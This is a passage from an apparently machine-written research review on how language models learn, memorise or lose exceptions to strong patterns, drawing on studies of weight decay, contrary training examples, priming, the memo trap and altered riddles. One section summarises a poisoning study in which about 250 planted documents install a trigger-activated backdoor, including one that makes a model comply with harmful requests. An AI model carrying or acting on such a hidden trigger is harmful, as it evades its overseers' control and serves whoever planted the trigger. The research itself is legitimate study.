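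A transformer can thus memorise arbitrary material after very few exposures, whereas the transformer in the translation task failed to learn its rarest exceptions in up to 25 passes. This suggests that the rule was the main obstacle. A random bit starts with a margin of about zero, because the model gives each value a probability of one half. An exception to a well-learned rule might start at −7. Each exposure then pushes the margin up about twice as strongly as it would at zero, but the margin stays negative for the first several exposures.

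The contrast between the two experiments doesn't prove this, because the models also differed in size and task. Under Nguyen's criterion, a model can also get ten bits in a hundred wrong, which would be far too lenient for a single contested word. A matched control would plant the same sequences in random data and in data that follows a rule. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar experiment, using training data with controlled amounts of structure, but leave open whether competition with a reusable pattern would strengthen or weaken the effect.

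### Whether a network learns, loses and relearns an exception

*The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (Sabatelli, 2026) reports a U-shaped course in a network that does not process language. The network receives a number x between 0 and 1 and has to return the height of a curve at that point. The curve follows the rule sin(2πx), except between x = 0.55 and x = 0.70, where it is 0.8 higher. The network has two hidden layers of 128 units. Sabatelli trained it for 1,200 passes through 256 examples, about 15% of them exceptional, and repeated the experiment with 20 random starting points. The proportions of regular and exceptional examples stayed the same throughout training, so a change in the data cannot explain a change in the answers.

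The *exception offset* is the network's output minus the rule's prediction, averaged over the middle of the exceptional stretch. It is 0 when the network follows the rule and 0.8 when it gives the exceptional answer. Like the margin, it is a continuous measure. The offset reached about 0.65 early in training, fell to 0.43 and then rose towards 0.8. As it fell, the error on exceptions grew several-fold while the error on regular examples kept shrinking.

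The dip was deeper when exceptions were rarer. Sabatelli varied their share of the examples from 2.5% to 40%. At 2.5%, or about six examples, the offset rose above 0.5 and then dropped by about 0.5, almost to the rule. At 40% it barely dipped. He also tried three other curves with the same raised stretch. The offset dipped on two of them, falling from 0.768 to 0.412 on one. On the third, it rose to the exceptional value with a dip of only 0.005. Sabatelli concludes that rarity alone does not determine the course of learning, and leaves open which property of the curve matters.

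The dip may arise because the curve lies below zero where the offset is measured, which weakens the claim that the network acquired the exception early. The sine curve averages about −0.70 over the part of the stretch where Sabatelli measures the offset, so a network that returned zero for every input would have an offset of 0.70 there without having learned anything about the exception. The other two curves that produced a dip are also well below zero there, at about −0.89 and −0.69. The curve without a dip is above zero, at about 0.48, so an output of zero would start with an offset of −0.48 and would only have to rise.

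On this reading, the network begins with a nearly flat output that happens to lie close to the exceptional answers. It then learns the sine curve, which pulls the output down, and learns the exception last. This also fits the effect of rarity, because a hundred examples can do much more than six to hold the output up. Comparing this network with one trained without any exceptions, as in the definition of counterfactual memorisation, would settle the matter. If the second network also had an offset of 0.65 early on, the exceptions did not cause it. Sabatelli does not report such a control.

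Learning a rule from many examples can make a network temporarily lose a correct answer in a neighbouring region with few examples, even though those examples stay in the training data. But this result is weak evidence that a network first memorises an exception and then overrides it.

### Weight decay and false sums

Experiments on arithmetic give much clearer evidence that a network can lose an exception it had memorised. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 97. They used half of the 9,409 possible pairs for training and replaced the answers to 35% of these with random numbers, which left about 1,650 false sums and 3,050 true ones. For example, the training data might give 5 as the sum of 40 and 70, although the correct answer is 13. Every false sum has its own context, because no pair occurs twice with different answers.

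The main network had one hidden layer of 500 units and trained for 2,000 steps, each on the full training set. The outcome depended on the strength of the weight decay.

| Weight decay | Accuracy on training examples, false sums included | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Answers to the false sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 100% | near 100% | the false answers |
| 5 | between 70% and 90% | near 100% | some false, the others corrected to the true sum |
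| 15 | about 65% | near 100% | the true sums |
| 20 | at chance by the end | at chance by the end | neither |

Without weight decay, the network learned the rule and also memorised the exceptions. This is the expected result under plain log-loss for exceptions with their own contexts, although Doshi and colleagues used squared error. With a weight decay of 15, the network gave the correct sum even for pairs that were always mislabelled in its training data. At 20, the network first learned the rule, but then its weights shrank towards zero and it lost what it had learned.

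Under weight decay, the networks first reached high accuracy on both the training examples and the unseen pairs, which means that they had memorised false sums. They then unlearned these sums, and accuracy on the training set fell abruptly to roughly the share of true sums, even though every step still presented all the false ones. Further training on the same data therefore removed exceptions that the networks had already learned, because the penalty on their weights outweighed the loss from getting those exceptions wrong.

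With enough training data, the network corrected some of the false sums even without explicit regularisation. Doshi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a one-layer transformer, and stronger weight decay again favoured the rule. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, could also make the original network correct its false sums, but it mostly prevented the transformer from learning properly.

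Weight decay may have erased the false sums that the networks had memorised. The units that stored these sums almost disappeared, and units that computed the rule took their place. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output, seems to have suppressed the false sums instead, since it left the storing units in place but reduced their influence. Doshi and colleagues did not measure how quickly the networks could relearn the false sums, so neither interpretation is certain.

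An earlier experiment seems to conflict with this. In *Grokking*, the paper that first described delayed generalisation, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small two-layer transformer to complete a table of 14,400 equations in which they had planted up to 3,000 wrong answers. They reported that the model did not correct the wrong answers. Every run reached 100% accuracy on its training data at some point, wrong answers included. Up to 1,000 wrong answers had little effect on accuracy on the unseen equations, but larger numbers made the rule much harder to learn.

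The two results are compatible. Doshi's networks also memorised false sums before unlearning them, and reaching 100% at some point does not rule out a later fall. The weight-decay penalties also differed greatly. Both groups used the AdamW optimiser, which in its usual form shrinks every weight at each step by the learning rate times the weight-decay setting. This shrinkage is 0.1% per step with the usual settings of Power and colleagues, and 15% in Doshi's network with a weight decay of 15.

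### When the rule loses ground

Exceptions can also keep a model from learning the rule. Friedman and colleagues measured this with BabyBERTa, a small transformer designed to learn from about as much language as a young child hears. It is trained to predict hidden tokens, with about 15% of tokens hidden on each pass. Every sentence consisted of three invented words followed by the same three in a different order. The rule swapped the first two words, and the exceptions swapped the last two. In the test, the model compared two sentences made of words absent from the training data, one in the rule's order and one in an order that never occurred in training, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

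Even without exceptions, the model learned nothing from 4,000 sentences or fewer in four passes. With ten passes, it learned nothing from 1,000 sentences but began to learn from 2,000. Adding exceptions reduced accuracy gradually. For 10,000 sentences, the tolerance principle predicts full learning with up to 10.9% exceptions and none above that threshold, but accuracy often stayed high well beyond it. Friedman and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results on each side of the threshold and tested for a jump between the two lines. None of the six tests on the word-order data found a significant jump.

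A second experiment used strings of 16 binary digits, with the rule that the first digit is 1. Learning this simpler rule took only about 400 strings with four passes, or 200 with ten. Accuracy again fell gradually as exceptions increased, with no significant drop at the threshold.

The effect of repetition is a separate problem for the principle, which counts types and so implies that a second pass through the same sentences should make no difference. With 4,000 sentences, BabyBERTa learned nothing after four passes but a substantial amount after ten. Its accuracy was also about the same for 4,000 sentences seen ten times as for 10,000 seen four times, a total of 40,000 presentations in each case. Its learning therefore seems to depend on the total number of presentations, although Friedman and colleagues do not exclude some role for types.

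The weakness in this objection is that four passes through 4,000 sentences in batches of 16 amount to only 1,000 updates, and the model failed at that point even when there were no exceptions. The extra passes may simply have given it time to learn. BabyBERTa also hides a new random selection of tokens on each pass, so the repetitions are not identical. The principle may still describe human learners. Friedman and colleagues cite experiments in which 14-month-old infants generalised a word-order rule from 11 regular sentences and 5 exceptions, but not from 10 and 6. The principle puts the limit for 16 sentences at 5.77 exceptions.

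Both experiments measured how well BabyBERTa extended the rule to new cases, but neither tested whether it had memorised the exceptions.

A model can also partly lose a general pattern it has learned when its training data has no planted exceptions. In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar tracked an 11.5-million-parameter model as it trained on text resembling simple children's stories. On three of their eight tests of structural knowledge, accuracy peaked between training steps 180 and 2,130 and then fell in all five runs. It dropped from 74% to 24% on the ends of sentences, from 87% to 66% on continuations after modal verbs and from 89% to 64% on the order of adjectives. Accuracy did not fall this way on most tests of associations between words.

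Li and Sreedhar describe this as a gap between memorisation and generalisation that opens during training, which they say they cannot fully explain. The falling scores alone do not show that memorised text replaced the lost patterns, because other patterns that better predict the training text might have replaced them. Li and Sreedhar present the result, obtained at one small scale, as a source of hypotheses.

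Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, give more direct evidence that memorisation can erode a pattern. They trained transformers on strings from an invented grammar with six categories of ten words, then compared the probabilities the models gave to training strings and to equally grammatical unseen strings. Early in training, both rose together towards the value expected from a model that knew the grammar perfectly and had memorised nothing. The smallest of the three models stayed close to that value for a million updates. The largest went on to raise the probability of the training strings and lower that of the unseen strings.

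Memorising the training strings lowers the loss further than the grammar alone can, so it is unsurprising that memorisation eventually wins. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) points out that this does not explain why a general solution should fade once it has formed. Such fading would matter for a planted exception because, if further training on a small dataset weakens the general pattern, the margin can rise even if the exception gets no stronger.

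### From small networks to large models

These designs support causal conclusions that observing a released model cannot. Hupkes and colleagues changed only the exception rate between otherwise identical runs, so the rate caused the transformer to end with the rule in one case and the exceptions in another. Doshi's comparison isolates the effect of weight decay in the same way. False sums also make memorisation easier to identify, because only memorising the example would lead a network that has learned modular addition to answer 5 to 40 plus 70, whereas a model could predict "paint" after a paragraph about decorating from the context alone.

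The number of exposures is the most serious obstacle to applying the results to large models. Doshi's network was trained on every false sum 2,000 times, and Sabatelli's on every exceptional point 1,200 times. A language model may be trained on the newsletter only once. A network can hold a rule and 1,650 exceptions after 2,000 exposures to each, but that is little evidence of what one exposure would achieve. The lowest rate in the translation task is closest to the newsletter's situation, and at that rate the rule won in two of the three architectures.

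Doshi and Sabatelli both trained with squared error, which limits the penalty for confidently giving the regular answer to an exception in the arithmetic task. Under log-loss, that penalty grows without limit as the probability the network gives the exceptional answer approaches zero. Training with log-loss would therefore push a network harder to memorise its exceptions, or at least to become less confident in the rule. The weight decay in Doshi's experiment, 15% per step, is also far stronger than language models normally undergo, so the experiment shows that weight decay can cause sudden unlearning, but not that it usually does.

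The effect of model size is hard to predict. Nguyen's results suggest that a larger model would need fewer exposures to memorise an exception, so thresholds from small networks may be too high. But a larger model trained on more text will usually have learned the general pattern more firmly, which makes the exception harder to learn. A long passage of natural text also makes its context much more distinctive than two numbers or a few letters can, which should make the exception easier to learn.

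Finally, every experiment with planted exceptions trained the network on the rule and the exceptions together from the first pass through the data. A pre-trained language model, by contrast, already has a well-established pattern for a common phrase when an experimenter introduces a contrary example.

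## Contrary examples taught to pre-trained models

A *contrary example* is a training example that contradicts a pattern the model already has. A model that has seen the proverb thousands of times already gives "milk" a far higher logit than "paint". If the margin is −7 when the newsletter first appears, "paint" has to gain 7 units on "milk" before greedy decoding produces it. Researchers study this kind of learning by continuing to train an existing model with a few new texts mixed into the data. They know how often the model has seen each text, and they can train a second copy without the texts for comparison.

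### What one exposure adds

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured the effect of individual exposures to a passage. They wrote 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and added them to the training of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They started from checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Forty of the passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart, another 40 appeared ten times in different paraphrases, and the last 40 appeared only once. Each step used a batch of 2,048 sequences, or about 4 million tokens. After every step, they recorded the log-probability of the phrase that completes a sentence about the passage.

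Each exposure raised this log-probability almost immediately. It peaked within about 50 steps, because the optimiser spreads the effect of an update over several steps, and then fell until the next exposure. The gains outweighed the losses, so the log-probability rose overall. The first exposure added the most, and later ones added smaller, roughly equal amounts.

If the gains are roughly equal, the number of exposures an exception needs depends on how far behind it starts. Suppose each exposure adds a net 0.5 to the log-probability of "paint". While "paint" is improbable, its margin over "milk" rises by almost the same amount, because the probability of "milk" barely changes. An exception that starts with a margin of −2 then needs about four exposures to draw level, and one that starts at −7 needs about fourteen.

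That extrapolation goes beyond the experiment, because the invented facts did not contradict a strong pattern from OLMo's earlier training. For example, nothing in that training favoured a particular answer about the government of Mars. Chang and colleagues also did not test what the models wrote, so their results do not show how many exposures a model needs before it writes a new phrase instead of an established one.

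### From a higher probability to recitation

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested the models' output. They took 100 passages of 256 tokens from web pages published after Pythia's training data was collected, and inserted them into the data as Pythia models continued training. Control models continued from the same checkpoints without the passages. This comes close to measuring counterfactual memorisation with a small fraction of the compute. They then measured the longest stretch of each passage that a model reproduced exactly under greedy decoding.

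After one exposure in a batch of 128 sequences, the model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced only about 12 tokens of a passage at best, and about 5 if the passage's tokens had been shuffled. These figures are probably too high for ordinary pre-training. Pythia's own batches held 1,024 sequences, which dilutes each passage further, and this test started with a fresh optimiser, which Huang and colleagues say gives the first few batches too much influence. They conclude that models up to this size are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage from one exposure. Nguyen and colleagues' small transformers sometimes memorised a sequence after one exposure, but only after long training on random sequences alone.

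The same model had seemed to memorise some rare texts during its original training. Of the memorised sequences in Huang and colleagues' sample, 6% occurred less than once in 5 million training examples. Of these rare sequences, 54% were templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, 21% were variants of other text, 17% continued an obvious sequence, such as a run of numbers, and 8% combined frequent patterns. General patterns could fill in much of the text in all four groups, but they could not supply the word where an exception departs from the pattern. In a separate analysis of 160-million-parameter models, the control model correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the other model had memorised. A recitation rate averaged over whole passages therefore tends to overstate how often a model gets the exceptional word right.

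The two studies cover ranges of pre-training that hardly overlap, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether further pre-training makes a model better at learning new text. Huang and colleagues compared Pythia checkpoints at 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps and found that later ones memorised longer stretches. At about 2 million tokens per step, the last of these had seen roughly 168 billion tokens, about as many as Chang and colleagues' earliest checkpoint. Chang and colleagues found no increase in the gain per exposure at later checkpoints.

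The studies' measures also differ. A better model starts with higher probabilities for ordinary text, so the same gain in probability leads greedy decoding to select more of a passage's tokens. But the better model is at a disadvantage at the contested word, because it is also more confident of "milk". More pre-training may therefore make the newsletter easier to recite up to "spilt" and harder to recite correctly after it. Neither study measured such a word separately.

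### Recognising the exceptional context

A model can restrict "paint" to the newsletter only if something in the text distinguishes the newsletter from other contexts. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) studied how the ease of detecting such a feature affects how much contrary evidence a model needs. Their models assign one of two labels to a sequence. A *target feature* always determines the right label, and a *shortcut* usually appears alongside the target feature. In the contrary examples, the shortcut appears without the target feature, and the label is the opposite of the one the shortcut suggests.

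In earlier work, a model called BERT was fine-tuned on a dataset of sentence pairs. When the two sentences shared their words, the second followed from the first 90% of the time. BERT learned to rely on shared words and failed on pairs such as "the lawyer followed the judge" and "the judge followed the lawyer", even though 10% of the training pairs with shared words contradicted this shortcut. Other researchers could recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy, so the model also had the information it needed to tell such sentences apart.

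Lovering and colleagues proposed that the outcome depends on how *extractable* each feature is, which they measured by minimum description length. Suppose someone has a set of sentences, and you want to send them labels recording whether each sentence contains a feature. You send the labels in blocks, and after each block the receiver trains a classifier on all the labels so far. For the next block, you need only enough bits to correct the classifier's predictions. If the feature is easy to detect, later blocks soon need very few bits, so the total is small. Relative extractability is the shortcut's total divided by the target's, so it is high when the target is easier to detect.

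Lovering and colleagues trained a small LSTM on an artificial task with 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, where the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network abandoned the shortcut completely when 200 sequences (0.1%) contradicted it. When the target was that the first and last numbers were equal, the network kept using the shortcut even when a large share of the data contradicted it. That target took about 398 kilobits to describe, compared with 0.37 kilobits for the shortcut.

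They then fine-tuned pre-trained models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target was that the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was that the noun just before the verb was singular. The training sets started with 2,000 examples, and the share of contrary examples ranged from zero to 50%. For each pair, Lovering and colleagues found the lowest share at which the model's test performance was nearly perfect. The easier the target was to extract relative to the shortcut, the smaller that share tended to be. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, T5 needed no contrary examples.

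The number of contrary examples needed to override a pattern therefore varies. The two-weight model gives a similar result if the cue for the exception is weak. With 1,000 regular examples and λ = 1, halving the strength of the specific feature raises the number of exposures needed for a tie from 9.3 to about 31. A ladder and a tin of green gloss are a strong cue, so a newsletter that mentions them should need fewer exposures than one that differs from other documents only in its punctuation.

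Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show the relationship to be causal. Their contrary examples also had an advantage over one-off exceptions, because the target feature explained the ordinary examples too, so the whole training set supported it. The ladder explains only the newsletter, so a model has to learn its link to "paint" from exposures to that document alone.

### When the exception spreads

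Learning an exception can change a model's answers in other contexts, where the pattern should still apply. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call this *priming*. They prepared 1,320 short texts, ranging from true to nonsensical, each containing one of 12 keywords. They trained a model on each text in a separate run, including the text once in every batch of eight examples for 20 to 40 consecutive steps. After learning a text which claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion, a model also wrote that polluted water can be vermilion.

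Sun and colleagues measured priming as the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over other prompts on the same theme. The best predictor of priming was the keyword's probability in the original text before training. Priming was common when that probability was below about 0.001 and slight when it was above. The relationship held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Differences in the test prompts cannot explain it, because texts with the same keyword shared the same prompts.

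A word that contradicts a strong pattern is improbable by definition, and priming is strongest for improbable words. Repeated training on the newsletter might therefore make "paint" more likely after every use of the proverb, even where the context doesn't mention a decorator. Part of any rise in the newsletter's margin would then reflect a weaker pattern, so an experimenter has to measure the margin in ordinary contexts too.

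Spacing made little difference to the relationship, which held whether the model saw the text at every step or every 50 steps. With one presentation every 20 steps, it appeared after only three presentations. Those three were enough to produce a detectable change in probability, but overriding what the model had already learned would take a much larger one. If a keyword's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, its priming score is 100, but the model will still almost never write it.

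Sun and colleagues tested whether the keyword's initial improbability caused the priming by rewriting the 48 texts that primed most. The new versions led up to the surprising idea in intermediate steps, which made the keyword less surprising. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still memorised the original statement. Selecting the strongest cases may exaggerate the fall, since extreme results tend to be milder when repeated. However, in PaLM 2 adding intermediate steps reduced priming more than plain rewording did, which supports a causal role for surprise.

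A second method discarded the largest 8% of the parameter updates and kept the rest. It reduced priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96% and left memorisation largely intact. Sun and colleagues cannot explain why it works, but the result suggests that training can store an exception without weakening the pattern elsewhere as much.

### Whether the count or the proportion matters

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on this question. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text, and planted documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. This backdoor failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training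 tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the backdoor had required a fixed share of the data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

The larger models in this comparison were also trained on more clean text. The extra text might have made the backdoor harder to learn while the greater size made it easier, so the two effects could have cancelled out. Souly and colleagues partly ruled this out by training their two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text. The backdoor was about as strong in each case. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The result again depended on the number of planted examples, even when the amount of harmless data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

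The logarithmic threshold of the two-weight model would be hard to distinguish from a constant in these experiments. Twenty times as many regular examples raise that threshold by only about five exposures, and the pre-training runs used only 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. The results are evidence against the other version of the model, in which weight decay acts on the average loss and the threshold is a fixed share of the data. One possible reason for this mismatch is that the two-weight model describes where training eventually settles, whereas a large language model usually stops training long before that point.

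Another difference is that every regular example in the two-weight model strengthens the rival continuation in the exceptional context, whereas ordinary web text never shows the trigger followed by a sensible sentence, and opposes the backdoor only by being generally coherent. In the fine-tuning experiment, the number of harmless requests grew a hundredfold, but the refusals of harmful requests, which compete directly with the planted behaviour, always matched the planted examples in number. Souly and colleagues therefore showed that unrelated data hardly dilutes a contrary example, but did not test whether a growing number of directly competing examples would dilute it.

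Every other document that contains the proverb competes with the newsletter in that way. A trigger is also easier to learn than the exception for two other reasons. It is an unusual string, which a model can detect as easily as Lovering and colleagues' network detected the number 2. And countless outputs would pass the test for gibberish, whereas to learn the exception, the model has to rank one particular word above a strong alternative.

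Unlike a backdoor, however, the newsletter's exception does not have to carry over to new prompts. Models can memorise a single repeated passage quickly, as Huang and colleagues found with 20 to 40 exposures. The figure of 250 is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for memorised exceptions.

Proportion can still matter because it affects how far apart exposures are. Chang and colleagues argue that if too much other training separates two exposures, the model loses the whole gain from the first before the second arrives. Their term *learnability threshold* refers to the longest interval at which learning still accumulates. For identical passages in the 7-billion-parameter model, their fitted curve for the remaining gain reaches zero after about 100 billion tokens. In Souly and colleagues' largest run, a planted document appeared about once every billion tokens, well inside that limit.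 So the two findings are compatible. The number of exposures may decide the result when they are fairly close together, while their frequency may matter more when they are very far apart. The 100-billion-token estimate is uncertain because it comes from extending a fitted line far beyond the measured period.

### Repetition, loss weight, learning rate and model size

Ten copies of a text are equivalent in the training objective to one copy with ten times the weight, but the two have different effects in actual training. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and varied the share of planted examples in each batch. When the share was higher, the model needed more planted examples in total to learn the backdoor. They suggest that learning it requires a certain number of successive updates. Copies in one batch all act on the same version of the model, whereas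 copies in later batches can build on earlier updates. The effect appeared only when planted examples filled a large part of a batch, so it should matter little for a rare document.

These experiments change the weight of a contrary example only indirectly, through the size of the batch. Because the loss is averaged over the batch, one passage among 128 has 16 times the weight of one among 2,048. Chang and colleagues found that the smaller batch gave larger gains per exposure, although the model also lost them sooner. In Huang and colleagues' single-exposure test, the model also recited a shorter stretch as the batch grew. But a smaller batch also makes all the other updates noisier and leaves less text between updates. Multiplying the loss on the contrary text and changing nothing else would isolate the effect of weight.

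Developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, so comparing early and late checkpoints also means comparing different learning rates. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the rate fell from 0.00028 at the earliest checkpoint to 0.00010 at the latest. The smaller steps might have hidden an improvement in the later model's ability to learn. Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment at one constant rate, and the later checkpoints still gained no more per exposure than the earlier ones.

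Souly and colleagues ran a similar check on three Pythia checkpoints. When trained at the same low learning rate, all three learned the backdoor within about four batches. They took roughly as many batches at their original learning rates, though the results were noisier where the rate was higher. But every example in those batches was planted, which is a far stronger signal than one newsletter among a thousand other texts. A change in learning rate could matter much more when the signal is weak.

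Chang and colleagues gave the two OLMo models the same initial learning rate and found that the larger one gained more per exposure. The gap may be smaller in ordinary training, because the smaller, 1-billion-parameter model normally uses a higher rate. Huang and colleagues found that a 2.8-billion-parameter model memorised longer stretches of text after 20 exposures than a 160-million-parameter model did after 40. This supports the conclusion that the larger model learns faster, but the unequal exposure counts prevent an estimate of how much faster.

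Neither comparison used text that specifically contradicted a strong pattern, so they do not show whether a larger model's faster gains outweigh its stronger initial preference for "milk". Measuring the starting margin and the gain per exposure separately, for the same contested words at several model sizes, would show which effect is larger.

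## Recitation against context in released models

In the experiments with contrary examples, researchers chose how often a model was trained on each text. People who study released models cannot control this, and for most commercial models they cannot even look up what the training data contained. They can only prompt the model and record whether it recites a familiar text or follows something else in the prompt.

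### Passages that models recite and passages they miss

Carlini and colleagues had more evidence than most observers because the GPT-Neo models they studied were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. In 2022 they reported that the share of passages a model recites grows log-linearly with model size, the number of copies of a passage in the data, and the length of the prompt. Each tenfold increase in one of these raises the share by an amount that is constant for that quantity, and for model size the rise was 19 percentage points. Their sample contained far more repeated text than the Pile does, so the trends matter more than the absolute shares. On randomly chosen passages of 1,000 tokens, the smallest model recited the last 50 tokens 4% of the time and the largest 7%.

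Some passages departed sharply from these trends. The largest model failed on a software licence notice with 5,526 copies because it inserted an extra comment marker before a web address, although it got the words right. The licence circulates in many layouts, and a prompt of 50 tokens may not show which one comes next. If so, several layouts share the same context, and thousands of copies are not enough for the model to reproduce one layout when others are more common. It is harder to explain why the model gave the painter J. M. W. Turner's identification number as 604 instead of 558 in a catalogue record with 3,030 copies.

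The same model recited some passages that had only two or three copies, including numbered lists in computer code and a job advertisement that ends with a standard equal-opportunities statement. Carlini and colleagues describe these passages as easy to complete, much like the rare sequences that Huang and colleagues found Pythia reciting.

The largest model did not recite 293 of the 4,812 passages that the smallest model recited. One was a conference announcement with a formatting error that cut "United Kingdom" to "United Kingdo". The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, reproduced the error, the next size up wrote "Kingdon", and the two largest wrote "Kingdom". The prompt already contained the whole sentence, including the error, so the smallest model may have copied it from there, although the result looks like a general pattern replacing a memorised exception as models grow.

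### The memo trap

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, found the same tendency in a larger test. They ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which models do worse as their training compute grows. In one winning task, the model had to repeat sentences exactly, including misspellings such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models corrected the error more often than small ones, which usually copied it. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions strengthened the trend in two of the model series.

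Another winner, the *memo trap*, tests whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with a famous phrase. A typical prompt asks for a quotation ending in "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The test compares the model's probabilities for "heavy" and "fonder", so guessing would score 50%. In most model series, accuracy on the 936 examples fell steadily as training compute grew. Two series, OPT and PaLM, improved slightly at their largest sizes, but both had started above chance and ended below it. GPT-4 also scored below chance, and below every GPT-3 model.

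In the memo trap, "fonder" is both the ending that the model has memorised and the one that the general pattern predicts. That ending conflicts with an instruction that appears only in the prompt. In the newsletter, the memorised "paint" conflicts with a next-token habit, and the model learned both in training. Failing the memo trap therefore does not show that memorised exceptions beat general patterns.

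McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. That would make a strong pattern harder to override in a larger model. The small models' better scores may have a simpler cause, though. A model that has barely learned the proverb has only a weak tendency to produce "fonder", and the word "heavy" has just appeared in the prompt, so the model can pass without understanding the instruction.

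The downward trend sometimes reverses in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the eleven winning tasks fell and then recovered as model size increased. With one worked example in the prompt, every task showed either this recovery or a flat trend.

### Altered puzzles and riddles

Well-known puzzles create a similar conflict in longer texts. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, edited 97 of them to make the answers obvious. In the original version of one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can all become maroon if each purple one meets a yellow one.

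Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so the horse's name no longer matters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for all nine models in *The Riddle Riddle* and for six of the ten that Malek and colleagues compared.

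| Study | Model | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malek and colleagues | GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 |
| | o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 |
| | DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 |
| | o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 |
| Fascendini and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 30.1 |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.4 | 38.0 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 91.1 | 43.5 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 93.5 | 46.6 |
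| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8 | 48.3 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 51.5 |
| | Qwen3.5 397B | 80.1 | 53.4 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 61.6 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 91.1 |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles than on the originals, with drops ranging from about 7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to almost 69 for Claude Opus 4.6. The 100 people Fascendini and colleagues tested did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the originals. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) also found that leading models solved almost all of 25 classic puzzles but did much worse on 149 variants.

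The models could make these errors by reciting a memorised answer to a particular riddle, or by applying a general pattern too widely, namely that questions phrased like riddles have a trick answer. Among their wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% used some kind of trick, which fits both explanations.

To test whether models had memorised particular riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and measured how closely it reproduced the rest. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, and the odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. Memory of the individual riddle therefore seems to account for some of the errors on altered versions, but it does not determine a model's score. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word,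 yet they had the lowest and highest scores on the altered versions.

Malek and colleagues used a different control, changing the setting of 64 of the simplified puzzles but keeping the logic, so that the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33% to 52%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 55% to 66% and o3's from 75% to 80%. All nine models tested this way improved, which suggests that the familiar wording caused part of the difficulty. However, language models drafted the new versions and may also have made some of them clearer.

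Expecting a trick is sometimes reasonable. "What do you call a fly with wings?" is an odd question if the answer is simply "a fly", and almost every question of this form in the training data will have had a clever answer. Fascendini and colleagues accept that expecting a trick may be a rational response to those statistics, but argue that a model should still check whether the question needs one. The drop remained even though their scoring allowed some alternative answers that made sense.

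### Whether step-by-step reasoning closes the gap

Some models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which may help them detect the alteration. Mensa, Zane and colleagues (*Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 with and without this reasoning. They gave it the beginnings of 100 Italian proverbs, each with four false endings and the option "none of the other answers", which was always correct. It scored 46% without reasoning and 73% with it. The best of the 13 models and settings, o3 with reasoning, scored 86%.

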